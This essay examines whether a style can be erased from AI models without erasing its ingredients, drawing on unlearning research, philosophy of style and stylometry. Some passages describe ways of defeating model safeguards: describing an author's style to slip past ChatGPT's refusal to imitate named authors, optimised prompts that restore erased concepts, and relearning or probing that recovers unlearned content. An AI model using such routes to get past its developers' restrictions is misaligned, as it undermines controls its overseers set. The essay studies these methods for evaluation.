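# Can a diffuse concept such as a style be removed from an AI model without removing its ingredients?

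## What the question asks and what "removed" can mean

Machine unlearning is research on changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned some of its training material. Concept erasure is closely related, and changes a model or its internal activity so that the model no longer represents or produces a chosen concept, such as a cat or a cartoon character. Unlearning began with individual people's data records, which are easier to pinpoint than a style. A style is a recognisable way of writing or depicting that belongs to a person, group or period. It consists of ingredients, which are features such as a word's frequency or a kind of brushstroke that also occur outside the style. A style is a diffuse concept because no single ingredient is enough to identify it. The question is whether a model can lose the style and keep the ingredients.

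Artists including the fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name had appeared in more requests to image generators than Picasso's, have already asked Stability AI to remove their work from its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Dupré reports in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that someone then made a generator specific to Rutkowski anyway. Rutkowski did not object to a model painting skies or dragons, and an image generator that could no longer paint a sky would be of little use.

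Writers have a version of the same dispute. *Copyright win* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI changed ChatGPT to turn down direct requests to imitate a named author, living or dead. When asked to imitate Stephen King, ChatGPT now declines to copy his "exact style" and offers an original piece built on "small-town dread" (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*). A request for John Steinbeck produced a 750-word story of the Depression, made from "broader qualities" such as economic hardship and vivid rural landscapes. These substitutes are more or less lists of ingredients. OpenAI appears to want to keep offering the ingredients while withholding the style, but it has not explained the change, and The Next Web (2026) found no matching rule for text in the company's published specification for its models. Hajdari also notes that a user who describes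 the style without naming the author may still get it, which would mean the style is still in the model.

### How the models work

A language model takes text from the user, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

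A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and takes the noise away in many small steps until a picture remains. *TRACE* (2025) describes how a separate component, the text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture at many of the steps.

Activations are hard to read because each number usually helps represent many things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that a feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as fur or a wheel.

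### A work, a representation and an ability

"Remove this artist" could mean removing a single work, the model's internal representation of the style, or its ability to produce new works in that style.

A single work, such as a painting, is the most definite target, but nobody can find it inside the weights and delete it like a file. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers can drop the painting from the training data and train a new model from scratch. This is very expensive, but it guarantees that the painting had no influence on the new weights. Cheaper methods are meant to approximate this result. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, defines the task as finding a model whose outputs come as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data.

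The guarantee covers only the training data, not what the model can produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. The data still included personal photographs in which Mickey happened to appear, and the model can still draw him on request. A style should be at least as hard to remove this way. If developers took every Stephen King novel out of a training set, it would still contain reviews, parodies and the work of imitators, along with all the other fiction about frightened small towns.

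The internal representation is whatever pattern in the activations stands for the style while the model works. Rutkowski and the novelists mostly object to the ability to imitate, since an imitation is a new work and need not copy any stored one. In a preregistered study (one whose plan the researchers fixed in advance), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had graduate training in fiction. Both sides wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 award-winning authors. Readers preferred the AI versions only after the models were fine-tuned on the author's output, according to The Register's *AI does a better job of ripping off the style*. So the ability to imitate comes in degrees, and a modest amount of further training can raise it a good deal, which complicates any claim to have removed it.

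### Four standards of success

Surveys agree that much of what researchers call unlearning is suppression, meaning that the unwanted material stops appearing in the outputs but the model may still be able to produce it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by whether their designers meant to remove material or suppress it, and argue that the methods meant for removal mostly suppress it too. Their main example is gradient ascent, which fine-tunes the model with the usual training objective reversed, so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. To limit damage to the model's other abilities, researchers usually add a retain set, a collection of examples on which the model must keep performing as before.

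The evidence against gradient ascent is indirect but quite persuasive. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, researchers compared a model's activations for invented facts it had unlearned, kept or never seen. If the unlearned facts were gone, their activations should have resembled those for the never-seen facts. Instead, the never-seen facts sat close to the kept ones and the unlearned facts formed their own cluster, so the model still distinguished them from facts it had never seen. When other researchers put a question about unlearned material next to an ordinary question, the model failed the ordinary question too, as if the unlearned material were a signal to answer badly.

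A claim that a style is gone can therefore mean several things. In rising order of difficulty:

1. The style no longer appears when a user names it.
2. No prompt brings it out.
3. Nobody can read it from the activations.
4. It is costly to relearn.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) use a wider scheme in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, asking for evidence on six points: how much of the target's influence remains, whether unrelated information survives, whether general abilities survive, whether the removal withstands attempts at recovery, whether it lasts through later updates, and whether the tests cover every place the target could be. Prompt attacks, readings of the activations and relearning all count as attempts at recovery. The order of these three tests reflects how hard they usually are to pass, but a method could in principle pass a later test and fail an earlier one.

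ChatGPT's refusals meet the naming standard but, if the loophole works, no other. The prompting standard can be much harder to meet. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measured how often a concept appeared in a diffusion model's pictures before and after erasure. Before erasure, it appeared 96.1% of the time. An erasure method called ESD reduced this to 26.5% under ordinary prompts, but the figure rose to 66.7% under prompts optimised to bring the concept back. Another method, Receler, includes such attacks in its training, and its figure stayed near 15% under both kinds of prompt. Erasure can therefore resist clever prompting, at least against the attacks tested.

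"No prompt" is a claim about every possible prompt, so no finite test can establish it. A test can also wrongly suggest that the model still contains the material. Some attacks directly adjust the numbers that the model receives in place of words. Ren and colleagues cite a finding that these attacks can make a model produce text it never learned, in which case the attacker has supplied the material.

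### Reading the activations

A model can still contain information that no prompt makes it output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested for this with probes, small decoders that they trained to turn a layer's activations back into text. In one test, they asked the model in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with negative preference optimisation, a common method, the model answered 2004, but a probe on a layer slightly before the last one still produced the correct answer, 2005.

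They also prove that this can happen in general. The last step of a language model scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change them. Suppose the unwanted content lies along one direction in the activations, and unlearning adjusts the last step so that movement along this direction raises all scores equally. If ε measures how far the adjustment falls short of that ideal, the information about the content that reaches the output is at most ε² times the variance of the content's signal. The information in the activations has a lower bound that depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise around it, but not on ε. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the content, while the activations hold as much information about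 it as before. The proof assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent of the content. Real models will not match that exactly, but the probe results suggest that the gap between the activations and the output is real.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to restore erased concepts in image models rather than only read them. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded less to a concept after erasure, then added the original model's values for those features to the edited model's activations, without changing its weights or the prompt. Erased objects often came back, but most painters' styles did not. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a style, but Shi and colleagues note two limits. A failure to restore a concept holds only for the directions and strengths they tried. And because the added values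 come from the original model, a success may show only that the edited model can use outside information, not that it still contained that information.

### Passing the first standard and failing the fourth

Reisizadeh and colleagues' experiments with news articles show how much the standards can differ. The researchers gave a language model the opening of an article it had learned and scored how closely its continuation matched the real one. The original model scored 56.3. After unlearning with the SURE method, it scored 0.0, and by that measure the articles were gone. The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on a small part of the unlearned material, and the score rose to 39.5. SAM, a method designed specifically to resist relearning, did no better, going from 0.0 to 41.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which trains the model against the probes, kept the score after fine-tuning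 to 26.8.

With two weaker methods, the scores after fine-tuning were 73.2 and 78.9, well above the original 56.3, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something new as well as reviving what it had. Separating the two effects requires a reference, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) supplies the natural one, a model retrained without the target data and then given the same fine-tuning. The main comparison of methods on the news articles includes no such model, so SURE's 39.5 is an upper limit on what had survived. Still, a rise from zero to more than two-thirds of the original score after so little training is hard to attribute to new learning alone.

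The reference matters even more for a style, because fine-tuning on an author's books makes a capable model a good imitator whether or not the author's style was erased first. "Costly to relearn" can therefore only sensibly mean that relearning takes about as much data and training as it would for a model that never had the style. Fine-tuning on the author's own work is the obvious attack, but others may also succeed. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained some unlearned biology after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose text, and that recovery grew with the overlap between the new text and the unlearned text. A style's ingredients are common in ordinary text, so fine-tuning on such text might also restore an erased style.

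A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning attacks on 11 unlearned versions of one language model. Two versions whose changes were confined largely to the target regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the unlearned questions. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed. Resistance to relearning is therefore not evidence of removal unless the model's remaining abilities are also measured.

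### What would count as a separable boundary

A style has a separable boundary in a given model if some change to the model removes the style and leaves every ingredient usable. Both the removal and the ingredients' usability need to be tested. Xu and colleagues give the general form as three conditions: the target's remaining influence is below one threshold, retained ability is above another, and unintended change elsewhere is below a third. All three must hold for every route, kind of attack and later date that the claim covers. Whoever makes the claim has to set the thresholds before looking at the results.

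For a style, the ingredients belong in the second and third conditions, and a broad test of general ability will not cover them. A language model that could no longer write short declarative sentences might still answer history questions. The proper test is to look for each ingredient outside the style, such as short sentences in a weather report if the target is Hemingway, or thick swirling paint in a picture by another painter if the target is Van Gogh.

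Deciding what to erase and what to preserve is difficult even before any engineering starts. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, lists this among the field's persistent problems. Bogen and colleagues illustrate it with Spiderman. Removing only the copyrighted pictures misses photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Removing everything related to the character also removes ingredients that should be preserved, including spiders, comic books, the colours red and blue, and the human figure.

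If "usable" meant usable in every combination, no style could be separated from its ingredients, because the style is itself one of those combinations. The word has to mean that the ingredients can be used alone and in the combinations that other people's work calls for, but not in the one that makes up the style. Whether a model contains anything that corresponds to that combination, beyond the ingredients, depends partly on how models store things and partly on what a style is.

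## What philosophers say a style is

Philosophers disagree about whether a style is in the features of finished works, in the artist's mind, or in the impression a work gives of how the artist made it. A change that removes a style on one account can therefore leave it intact on another. These accounts concern human artists, mostly painters and novelists, so the question for now is what it would take to remove a style from a painting or a painter.

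### Features that point to a maker

Nelson Goodman (1975), in *The Status of Style*, argues that an artist's choice of subject can be part of their style. He rejects the common view that subject is what an artist says and style is how the artist says it. Architecture and most music have no subject, so their style cannot be a way of saying anything. Bradley (2015), in *Pictorial Representation and the Significance of Style*, discusses two of Goodman's examples. In the first, two historians write about the same period, one about battles and the other about social change. In the second, a poet's style lies partly in a preference for fragile things over powerful ones.

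Goodman, as quoted by Michael Shapiro on the blog Language Lore, counts a property as stylistic only if it associates a work with one artist, period, region or school rather than another. A signature, a label or the chemistry of the paint can also do this, but Goodman excludes them because they are not part of what the work says, expresses or exemplifies. To exemplify a property is to serve as a sample of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) gives the example of a tailor's swatch, which is a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape.

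On this account, removing a style means breaking its association with the maker. An ingredient that many painters use does not identify any one of them, so it can stay as long as the ingredients together no longer identify the painter in question. The subject may also have to change, because someone who rewrote a Hemingway story in long, ornate sentences but kept the bullfight might leave part of the style in place.

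Whether a property identifies one maker also depends on what other makers do. If every painter adopted Van Gogh's swirling brushstrokes, they would no longer identify him, even though his own paintings hadn't changed. Shapiro adds that there is no procedure for finding stylistic features and no fixed list of them, since a feature that is stylistic in one work may not be in another.

In a lecture, the critic A. C. Bradley doubted that a single work can lose its style and keep everything else. He distinguished a poem's subject, which other poems can share, from its content, which is the subject as that particular poem realises it. Two sonnets about love share a subject and a form but can still say different things in different styles. Rewording one of them keeps its subject but loses its content. This holds for readers who care about the poem as a poem, but a reader who only wants to know the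 poem's subject loses nothing in the paraphrase.

### Style in the artist

Richard Wollheim distinguished general style from individual style, and most later writers have used this distinction. General style is the style of a period, a school or a broad tendency such as classicism, and it is a set of features. Riggle (2015), in *Personal Style and Artistic Style*, gives the example of rococo, with its florid ornament, lively movement and asymmetrical patterns. A restorer could remove rococo from a painting only by removing enough of those features. Individual style belongs to the artist and explains some of the features of the artist's works. Wollheim called it psychologically real, meaning that it is part of the artist's mind and guides the work.

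According to Riggle, Wollheim held that an individual style has three parts. The first is a set of concepts that let the artist treat things such as outlines, shading and brushstrokes as resources. The second is a set of rules for using those resources, such as avoiding outlines, keeping to earth tones and leaving edges soft. The rules usually include a higher one that coordinates the others, such as keeping the canvas simple and clean. The third is a disposition to act on the rules. Wollheim also thought that a painter's style lay partly in the body's habits of movement.

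An artist could lose some of these parts and keep others. A painter who lost only the disposition could still follow the rules on request, and one who forgot the rules could still use the resources, such as earth tones and soft edges, in some other way. So on Wollheim's account, an artist could lose a style and keep its ingredients.

Wollheim said little about what the disposition is. Jenefer Robinson argues that it comes from the artist's personality, so that style is a way of doing something that expresses the artist's character, attitudes and cast of mind. A list of recurrent features may be enough to identify a maker, but Robinson (1998), in *Artistic style*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that it misses a style's unified "physiognomy", or expressive character. This unity is to be expected if a style expresses one personality. Robinson also argues that a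 signature is usually not part of a style, even when it is on every canvas, because it expresses nothing about the painter.

If Robinson is right, removing a list of recurrent features might not remove a style, because the same personality might show itself through other features. On a strict version of the theory, which the entry associates with the philosopher Arthur Danto, a forgery has no style even if it has every ingredient of the original and nobody can tell the two apart, because the forger is deliberately imitating and expresses nothing of their own. The absence of style in this sense would not satisfy a painter whose complaint was about forgeries.

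### The Tolstoy objection

Robinson raised the best-known problem for the personality theory. Tolstoy was arguably querulous and intolerant, but the personality that comes across in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate and understanding. If style expressed the author's actual personality, *Anna Karenina* would not be in Tolstoy's style.

Robinson replied that the personality that matters is the one the work implies, whether or not the author had it. Hopkins and Riggle (2021), in *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals*, object that this gives up her original idea, since a merely implied personality is not psychologically real. Another reply, which they credit to Aaron Meskin, narrows the personality to traits the artist has when making art. Tolstoy could then be compassionate as a novelist and intolerant at home. But this is too broad, because a painter who always buys the same brand of paint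 has a regular disposition in making art, and the brand is not normally part of the style.

Kendall Walton's account resembles Robinson's reply. For Walton, a work is in a flamboyant style if it appears that the artist made it in a flamboyant manner. Currie (2021), in *The agency in art*, accepts much of this but worries about natural objects such as Half Dome, a mountain in Yosemite that looks as if someone had sliced it with a giant knife but has no style. Currie therefore says that an object has a style only if somebody made it, and that its style depends partly on how they seem to have made it. That appearance must also result from the making, not from an accident. Currie still doubts that this covers every case. Part of Milton's style in *Paradise Lost* is blank verse with a distinctive rhythm, which describes what Milton produced and implies little about how he worked.

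On Walton's account, removing a style means changing how the work seems to have been made. A few visible corrections could be enough to make a drawing look laboured instead of dashed off, with nearly every line still in place. The artist's real character does not matter, so a good imitation can have the style too.

### El Greco's student

Hopkins and Riggle offer a third reply to the Tolstoy objection. They argue that style expresses the artist's ideals for the work. An ideal, in their sense, is a conception of artistic excellence that guides the artist and that the artist identifies with, for example that the work should be bold, calming or clean. An intolerant man can aspire to write compassionate novels. Artists need not have fully formed ideals in advance, and may discover them only by making the work.

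Hopkins and Riggle test the theory on painted clouds. Corot's landscapes nearly always have clouds, and they take this to express an ideal of capturing the quiet beauty of ordinary days. If Corot did not much care how the clouds looked, then the fact that he painted them belongs to his style, but the way he painted them does not. El Greco sought an art of exaggeration and could leave clouds out, but any he did paint had to have the same feverish energy as his figures, so the way he painted clouds belongs to his style even though their presence does not.

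Suppose El Greco has a student who learned to paint clouds from him and does it by rote. The student's clouds look exactly like the master's. According to Hopkins and Riggle, the look of the clouds is part of El Greco's style but not the student's, because it expresses no ideal of the student's. If the student also shares Corot's love of ordinary scenery, painting clouds is part of his style, but the way they look still isn't. The rival theories would probably count the look as part of his style too. The student has a settled disposition to paint clouds that way, and if turbulent clouds imply a restless personality behind El Greco's canvas, they seem to imply one behind the student's as well.

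If Hopkins and Riggle are right, nobody can tell whether a feature is stylistic by looking at it, and a feature can stop being stylistic without changing. But the example will only persuade readers who already feel that clouds painted by rote do not count as stylistic, and Hopkins and Riggle admit that some may disagree. McMahon's *Perceptual Constraints and Perceptual Schemata* (2003) defends a notion of style that leaves out the artist's intentions and depends on the choice, treatment and combination of visual elements. By that standard, clouds that look the same are the same in style. McMahon notes that Van Gogh came to look like an expressionist only in light of later painters. "Style" may have more than one meaning, and McMahon lists five.

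Hopkins and Riggle also leave room for a different conclusion about the student. They distinguish what makes a work belong to a style from whose style it is, and they remark that forgers and workshop assistants can work in styles they do not own. El Greco's ideals did shape the student's clouds, through the training, so there is a fair case that the clouds are in El Greco's style even though they are not in the student's.

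On this theory, an artist who loses a style gives up the ideals but doesn't have to lose any skill. Picasso, for example, changed his style radically without having to forget how to draw.

### Why a style hangs together

An artist could hold unrelated ideals, yet the work usually looks unified, and a theory of style should explain why. Hopkins and Riggle's explanation depends on ideals being abstract. For example, an artist's ideal might be that the work should be clean and sparing, and thin pencil lines are a way to achieve that rather than an ideal themselves. The palette, the composition and the choice of what to leave out are other ways, and a drawing with sparing lines but lavish colours would express the ideal badly. Each ideal therefore tends to affect many features of the work.

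When a style has several ideals, they compete for the same features. The line has to be both clean and economical, and the palette both subtle and sparing. This works only if the ideals are compatible, so the ideals tend towards unity too. Hopkins and Riggle describe these as tendencies and accept that some styles may be disunified. They add that people experience a style as a Gestalt, a whole that organises its parts, and that this whole conveys the artist's ideals. It is less clear what experiencing a Gestalt would mean for a literary style such as Henry James's, which can't be seen or heard.

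This is a reason to expect a style to be diffuse that doesn't depend on how computers work. Removing the sparing quality from a drawing would mean changing the line, the palette, the composition and the selection of detail. Each of these also serves other ideals, which the change might spoil. A loosely unified style should be easier to take apart, since its features are less closely related.

### Why no list of features settles it

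Even a full account of the ingredients may not determine the style. Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that words such as "delicate" and "balanced" apply to works because of their ordinary features, such as colours and lines, but that no list of those features guarantees that the word applies. For example, a drawing with pale colours and thin lines may be delicate or insipid. Sibley also thought that a slight change to the ordinary features could change whether the word applies. Descriptions of artists' styles are full of such words, and "looks like a Van Gogh" seems to behave in much the same way, though Sibley was not writing about the styles of particular artists.

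Sibley did allow that ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a picture painted entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. This suggests that one certain way to remove a quality is to ban something it requires. A painter limited to pale pastels will never produce a garish picture, but the limit also removes an ingredient, bright color, that the painter could have used in pictures that aren't garish.

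Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, from the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), raises a related difficulty. Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found no single feature, only overlapping similarities, like the build, eyes and walk that recur in different members of a family. He compared this to a thread whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres, none of which runs its whole length. Munsterberg, in *Stylistic Analysis*, similarly says that an artistic style exists when enough works share enough visual elements for the combination to be recognisable, and that there are always major works that do not fit. A painter's first and last pictures may have little in common and be linked mainly by the pictures in between. If styles work this way, removing any one ingredient would leave most of the style in place.

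Giombini points out in *Provenential Properties, Style, and the Aesthetic Value of History* that people still learn to recognise a style such as the baroque through exposure to many examples, and that a listener who knows both conductors can tell Herbert von Karajan from Riccardo Muti by ear. Such a listener may be unable to explain how. Someone who wants to remove a style may likewise have to specify it by examples, because nobody can define it.

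### The melody argument

An argument about melodies seems to show that a style and its ingredients must be separable. Playing a melody's notes in a different order destroys the melody but keeps every note. Conversely, as the philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels pointed out in 1890, a melody can survive the replacement of every note when it is moved to a different key. A melody is therefore something other than its notes. If a style is something other than its ingredients in the same way, it should be possible to remove the style and keep the ingredients.

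This is right, within limits, for a single work. Rearranging the parts of a painting can destroy its style while leaving the colours and brushstrokes intact. The analogy is weaker for prose, because shuffling the words on a page does not change how often each word occurs, and word frequencies alone can help identify an author.

The argument fails for an ability. A pianist who can play every note in any order can play the melody. Removing this ability would require restricting how she combines notes, for example by making her unable to play the melody's last five notes after its first seven. She could still play a recognisable version with one note changed, so the restriction would also have to cover near variants, some of which are likely to be phrases from other tunes.

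Still, pianists do forget melodies without losing any skill. "Can play the melody" can mean being able to play it from a score or being able to play it when asked for it by name, and a pianist who has forgotten a tune can do only the first. A tune of twelve notes, each drawn from the twelve in an octave, is one of 12¹² (about nine trillion) possible sequences, even ignoring rhythm, so she is very unlikely to find it by chance. She no longer knows which sequence to play. In Wollheim's terms, she has lost a rule and kept the resources. So a melody can be removed from someone's knowledge, but not from an unrestricted skill at combining notes.

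A forgotten style is harder to recover than a forgotten melody in one way and easier in another. A style has no score, and if Sibley is right it could not have a complete one, so nobody can simply dictate it to a person who has forgotten it. But a melody is a single sequence, whereas a style covers any number of works, including works that nobody has made yet. There are therefore far more ways to arrive at something in the style, and a few examples may be enough to show a person how.

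### From artists to models

Several of these accounts leave open whether a machine can have a style of its own. Hopkins and Riggle suggest that people may find style in a computer's output only because they are used to finding it in human work. The question of removal does not depend on the answer, because Rutkowski and the novelists are concerned about their own styles, and a model could work in a style that is not its own, as a forger or workshop assistant does.

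Riggle imagines an art student who starts with no artistic concepts and, after gruelling training, can paint anything in a thousand different ways, none of which appeals to him as his own. Riggle uses the case against Wollheim to show that someone can have concepts and rules for painting and still lack an individual style. The student is the closest human comparison to an image generator, which can produce El Greco's clouds without holding El Greco's ideals. Removing El Greco's style from the student would mean leaving him with the other 999 ways of painting and every technique they require.

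Goodman's and Walton's accounts provide the most practical tests of whether that has happened, because they apply to the student's pictures and require no theory of his mind. The pictures should no longer point to El Greco or look as if El Greco had painted them. This requirement is strict because subject matter can belong to a style. For example, the "small-town dread" that ChatGPT offers in place of Stephen King's exact style may itself be part of King's style.

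Whether the removal can succeed depends on what the student has learned. If he learned El Greco's manner as a separate set of rules for using techniques he would have anyway, he can forget the rules and keep the techniques. But he may have no such rules, and instead work out from a description or a few examples how to combine what he already knows. Then he has nothing separate to forget, like the pianist who can play any notes in any order. A trained model could be in either position, and its position may differ from one style to another.

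## Which features carry a writer's style, and what happens when they are taken away

Stylometry is the statistical study of style, usually used to work out who wrote a text. It relies on something like Goodman's test, since a feature is useful only if it helps distinguish one writer from another. Researchers have spent decades finding such features in prose. They have also tested whether they can still identify the author after withholding those features from a classifier or changing the text to remove them.

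### The Federalist papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Twelve of them are credited to Hamilton in some later lists and to Madison in others. The two men wrote in the same elaborate style. In the essays whose authorship is undisputed, Hamilton's sentences average 34.55 words and Madison's average 34.59.

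Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, compared how often Hamilton and Madison used particular words. The historian Douglass Adair had told them that "while" and "whilst" separated the two quite well. "Upon" worked even better, since Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

A simplified model assumes that each man uses "upon" at random, at a steady average rate. In a 2,000-word essay, Hamilton would use it six times on average, and the chance of his not using it at all is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. Madison would average one use in every three such essays, and his chance of not using it in a given essay is about 72%. An essay of that length with no "upon" is therefore nearly 300 times as probable if Madison wrote it as if Hamilton did. Most words are much weaker evidence, but if they are roughly independent, their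 ratios multiply, and many modest ratios can produce an enormous one. Writers also change their rates from one essay to the next, and Mosteller and Wallace's main model allows for this, which makes the odds less extreme.

Mosteller and Wallace compared how often 30 words were used and concluded that Madison wrote all 12 disputed Federalist essays. After some downward adjustments to the odds, Madison was favoured by 80 to 1 for No. 55, the weakest case, and by 800 to 1 for the next weakest.

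"Upon" was the best single word, but eight very common words ("to", "this", "there", "on", "of", "by", "an" and "also") together provided more evidence. This surprised Mosteller and Wallace, who had put a good deal of effort into finding clever markers. Hamilton and Madison both used all eight words, so much of the difference between their prose lay in slightly different rates of using words that no writer of English can do without.

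A difference between two editions of No. 58 shows how little a single word matters. The newspaper version contained an "upon" that was dropped from a later book edition, which Mosteller and Wallace mostly used. Restoring the word divides the odds for Madison by about 16, but they are still about four million to one before the downward adjustments. Mosteller and Wallace found almost no other one-word change between editions that mattered at all.

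### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, called Delta, which became one of the standard tools of stylometry. Some common words are far more frequent than others, so Delta first puts them on the same scale. For each word, the researcher takes its frequency in a text, subtracts the average frequency across a collection of texts, and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. The result, called a z-score, is 1.0 when the word's frequency in the text is one standard deviation above the average.

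Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts, or between those of a text and an author's known work. For n words,

Δ(T, A) = ( |z₁(T) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(T) − zₙ(A)| ) / n

and the author with the smallest Delta is the best candidate. Here is an example with three words and two candidates:

| | Text | Author A | Author B | Gap from A | Gap from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
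| Word 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Word 2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Word 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Delta | | | | 0.20 | 1.07 |

Author A is the better match. This holds even if the researcher leaves out the first word, which separates the candidates most and which someone hiding the author might target first. Without that word, Delta is still 0.20 for A and falls only to 0.90 for B. Real studies usually use a hundred words or more, so losing one makes even less difference.

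Delta might distinguish an author by a few words with extreme z-scores or by a whole pattern of mostly small ones. The first kind of style would be easy to remove, but the second would not. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* by asking why a newer version of Delta worked better than the original. The newer version compares texts by the cosine of the angle between their lists of z-scores, which depends on the proportions of the scores and not on their overall size. Evert and colleagues found that this was the decisive improvement. The profile of deviations across the most frequent words identifies an author, and neither the size of the deviations nor a few particular words can account for the identification.

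In the three-word example, suppose the writer tones down every habit to a quarter of its strength, so that the z-scores become 0.25, −0.125 and 0.2. Delta, the original measure, is now 0.64 for A and 0.49 for B, which wrongly makes B the closer match. The cosine is still 0.97 for A and −0.62 for B, where 1 means identical proportions. Weakening a style evenly can therefore make Delta fail without affecting the cosine. To defeat both measures, the writer would have to change the proportions, or bring every word so close to its average rate that no pattern was left.

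This fits the philosophers' suggestion that each of an artist's ideals affects many features of the work, although no one thinks Hamilton had an ideal about using the word "upon".

### Unmasking

*Measuring Differentiability* (Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow, 2007) uses the removal of features to test whether a given author wrote a given book when there is no complete list of other candidates. If a classifier can be trained to distinguish the book from the author's other work, that is poor evidence that somebody else wrote it. A classifier could distinguish Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his own other work with more than 98% accuracy, just as it could from the work of Herman Melville and James Fenimore Cooper.

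The reason was that a handful of words did all the work of separating it from Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*. One novel uses "she" more and the other uses "he" more. Koppel and colleagues guessed that two books by the same author differ in only a few such words, whereas books by different authors differ in many. Their method, which they call unmasking, goes as follows:

1. Cut both sets of writing into chunks of at least 500 words and count the 250 most common words in each chunk.
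2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and measure its accuracy on chunks that it has not seen.
3. Remove the three words that point most strongly to one set and the three that point most strongly to the other.
4. Train a new classifier on the remaining words, and repeat.

When the same author wrote both sets, accuracy soon collapses. When the authors are different, it declines slowly, because the next classifier can use other words. The contrast was clearest in the sixth round, by which point the procedure had removed 36 of the 250 words.

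Koppel and colleagues tested unmasking on 21 mostly nineteenth-century books by 10 authors, which gave 209 pairs of a book and a possible author. It recognised 19 of the 20 true pairs and rejected 181 of the 189 false ones, an accuracy of 95.7%. A more conventional method, which learned a boundary around each author's known work, recognised only 6 of the true pairs. Unmasking wrongly attributed Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to both of her sisters. The three sisters' stylistic profiles may be so similar that removing one would damage the others.

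They also applied the method to an author who had probably tried to hide his identity. Ben Ish Chai, a leading rabbi in nineteenth-century Baghdad, published a collection of 524 legal letters that he claimed to have found in an archive. Historians believe he wrote them himself. These letters differed most from his acknowledged ones in their standard sign-off phrases, which he may have changed on purpose. Unmasking removed those phrases first, and the remaining difference then shrank much faster than it did for four other rabbis of the same time and region.

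This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to remove a style. The features a person would think of changing are probably the conspicuous ones, which are also the ones an investigator can most easily do without. But unmasking deletes words only from the classifier's data and leaves the prose unchanged. It therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to rewrite a text so that the other 214 words also stopped pointing to the author.

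### How many changes it takes to disguise a text

Kacmarcik and Gamon (2006), in *Obfuscating Document Stylometry to Preserve Author Anonymity*, used the Federalist papers to estimate how much effort it takes to hide a document's authorship. They assumed that Madison wrote the 12 disputed essays and wanted to pass them off as Hamilton's. For each word, they found the threshold frequency that best separated the two men's writing, then adjusted the word's count in each disputed essay until its frequency was on Hamilton's side.

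Their first list contained the words that best distinguished the two men, regardless of how often they appeared, including "whilst", "wished" and "consequently". After they adjusted these words, a classifier still attributed half of the essays to Madison. They then restricted the list to words and punctuation marks that at least one of the men used more than once per thousand words. The top 14 were mostly plain words such as "on", "there", "to", "by", "in" and "and". For No. 49, the changes were to add six uses of "upon" and seven of "to", remove nine of "on", and make about two dozen smaller adjustments. This time, five different classifiers, each based on a word list from an earlier study, attributed all 12 essays to Hamilton.

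The average was 14.2 changes per thousand words, or about 60 per essay. The true rate may be higher. Kacmarcik and Gamon give essay lengths roughly twice those in Mosteller and Wallace, perhaps because they counted more than words. Using Mosteller and Wallace's lengths, the rate is about 30 per thousand. At either rate, at least 95% of the text would stay the same.

Mosteller and Wallace thought it unlikely that Hamilton had drafted the disputed essays and Madison had then revised them, partly because it would have taken enormous revisions to make all the word rates match Madison's. The two findings are compatible, because misleading a classifier that has to choose between two authors takes far fewer changes than making a text by one typical of the other.

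The disguise also worked less well against a classifier that used more words. Confidence that Madison was the author fell by 99% with three words, but by 75% with 70. Kacmarcik and Gamon call this kind of disguise "shallow". They also propose a "deep" kind, in which the writer uses unmasking to see what remains after the obvious markers have gone, and can then decide how far to continue.

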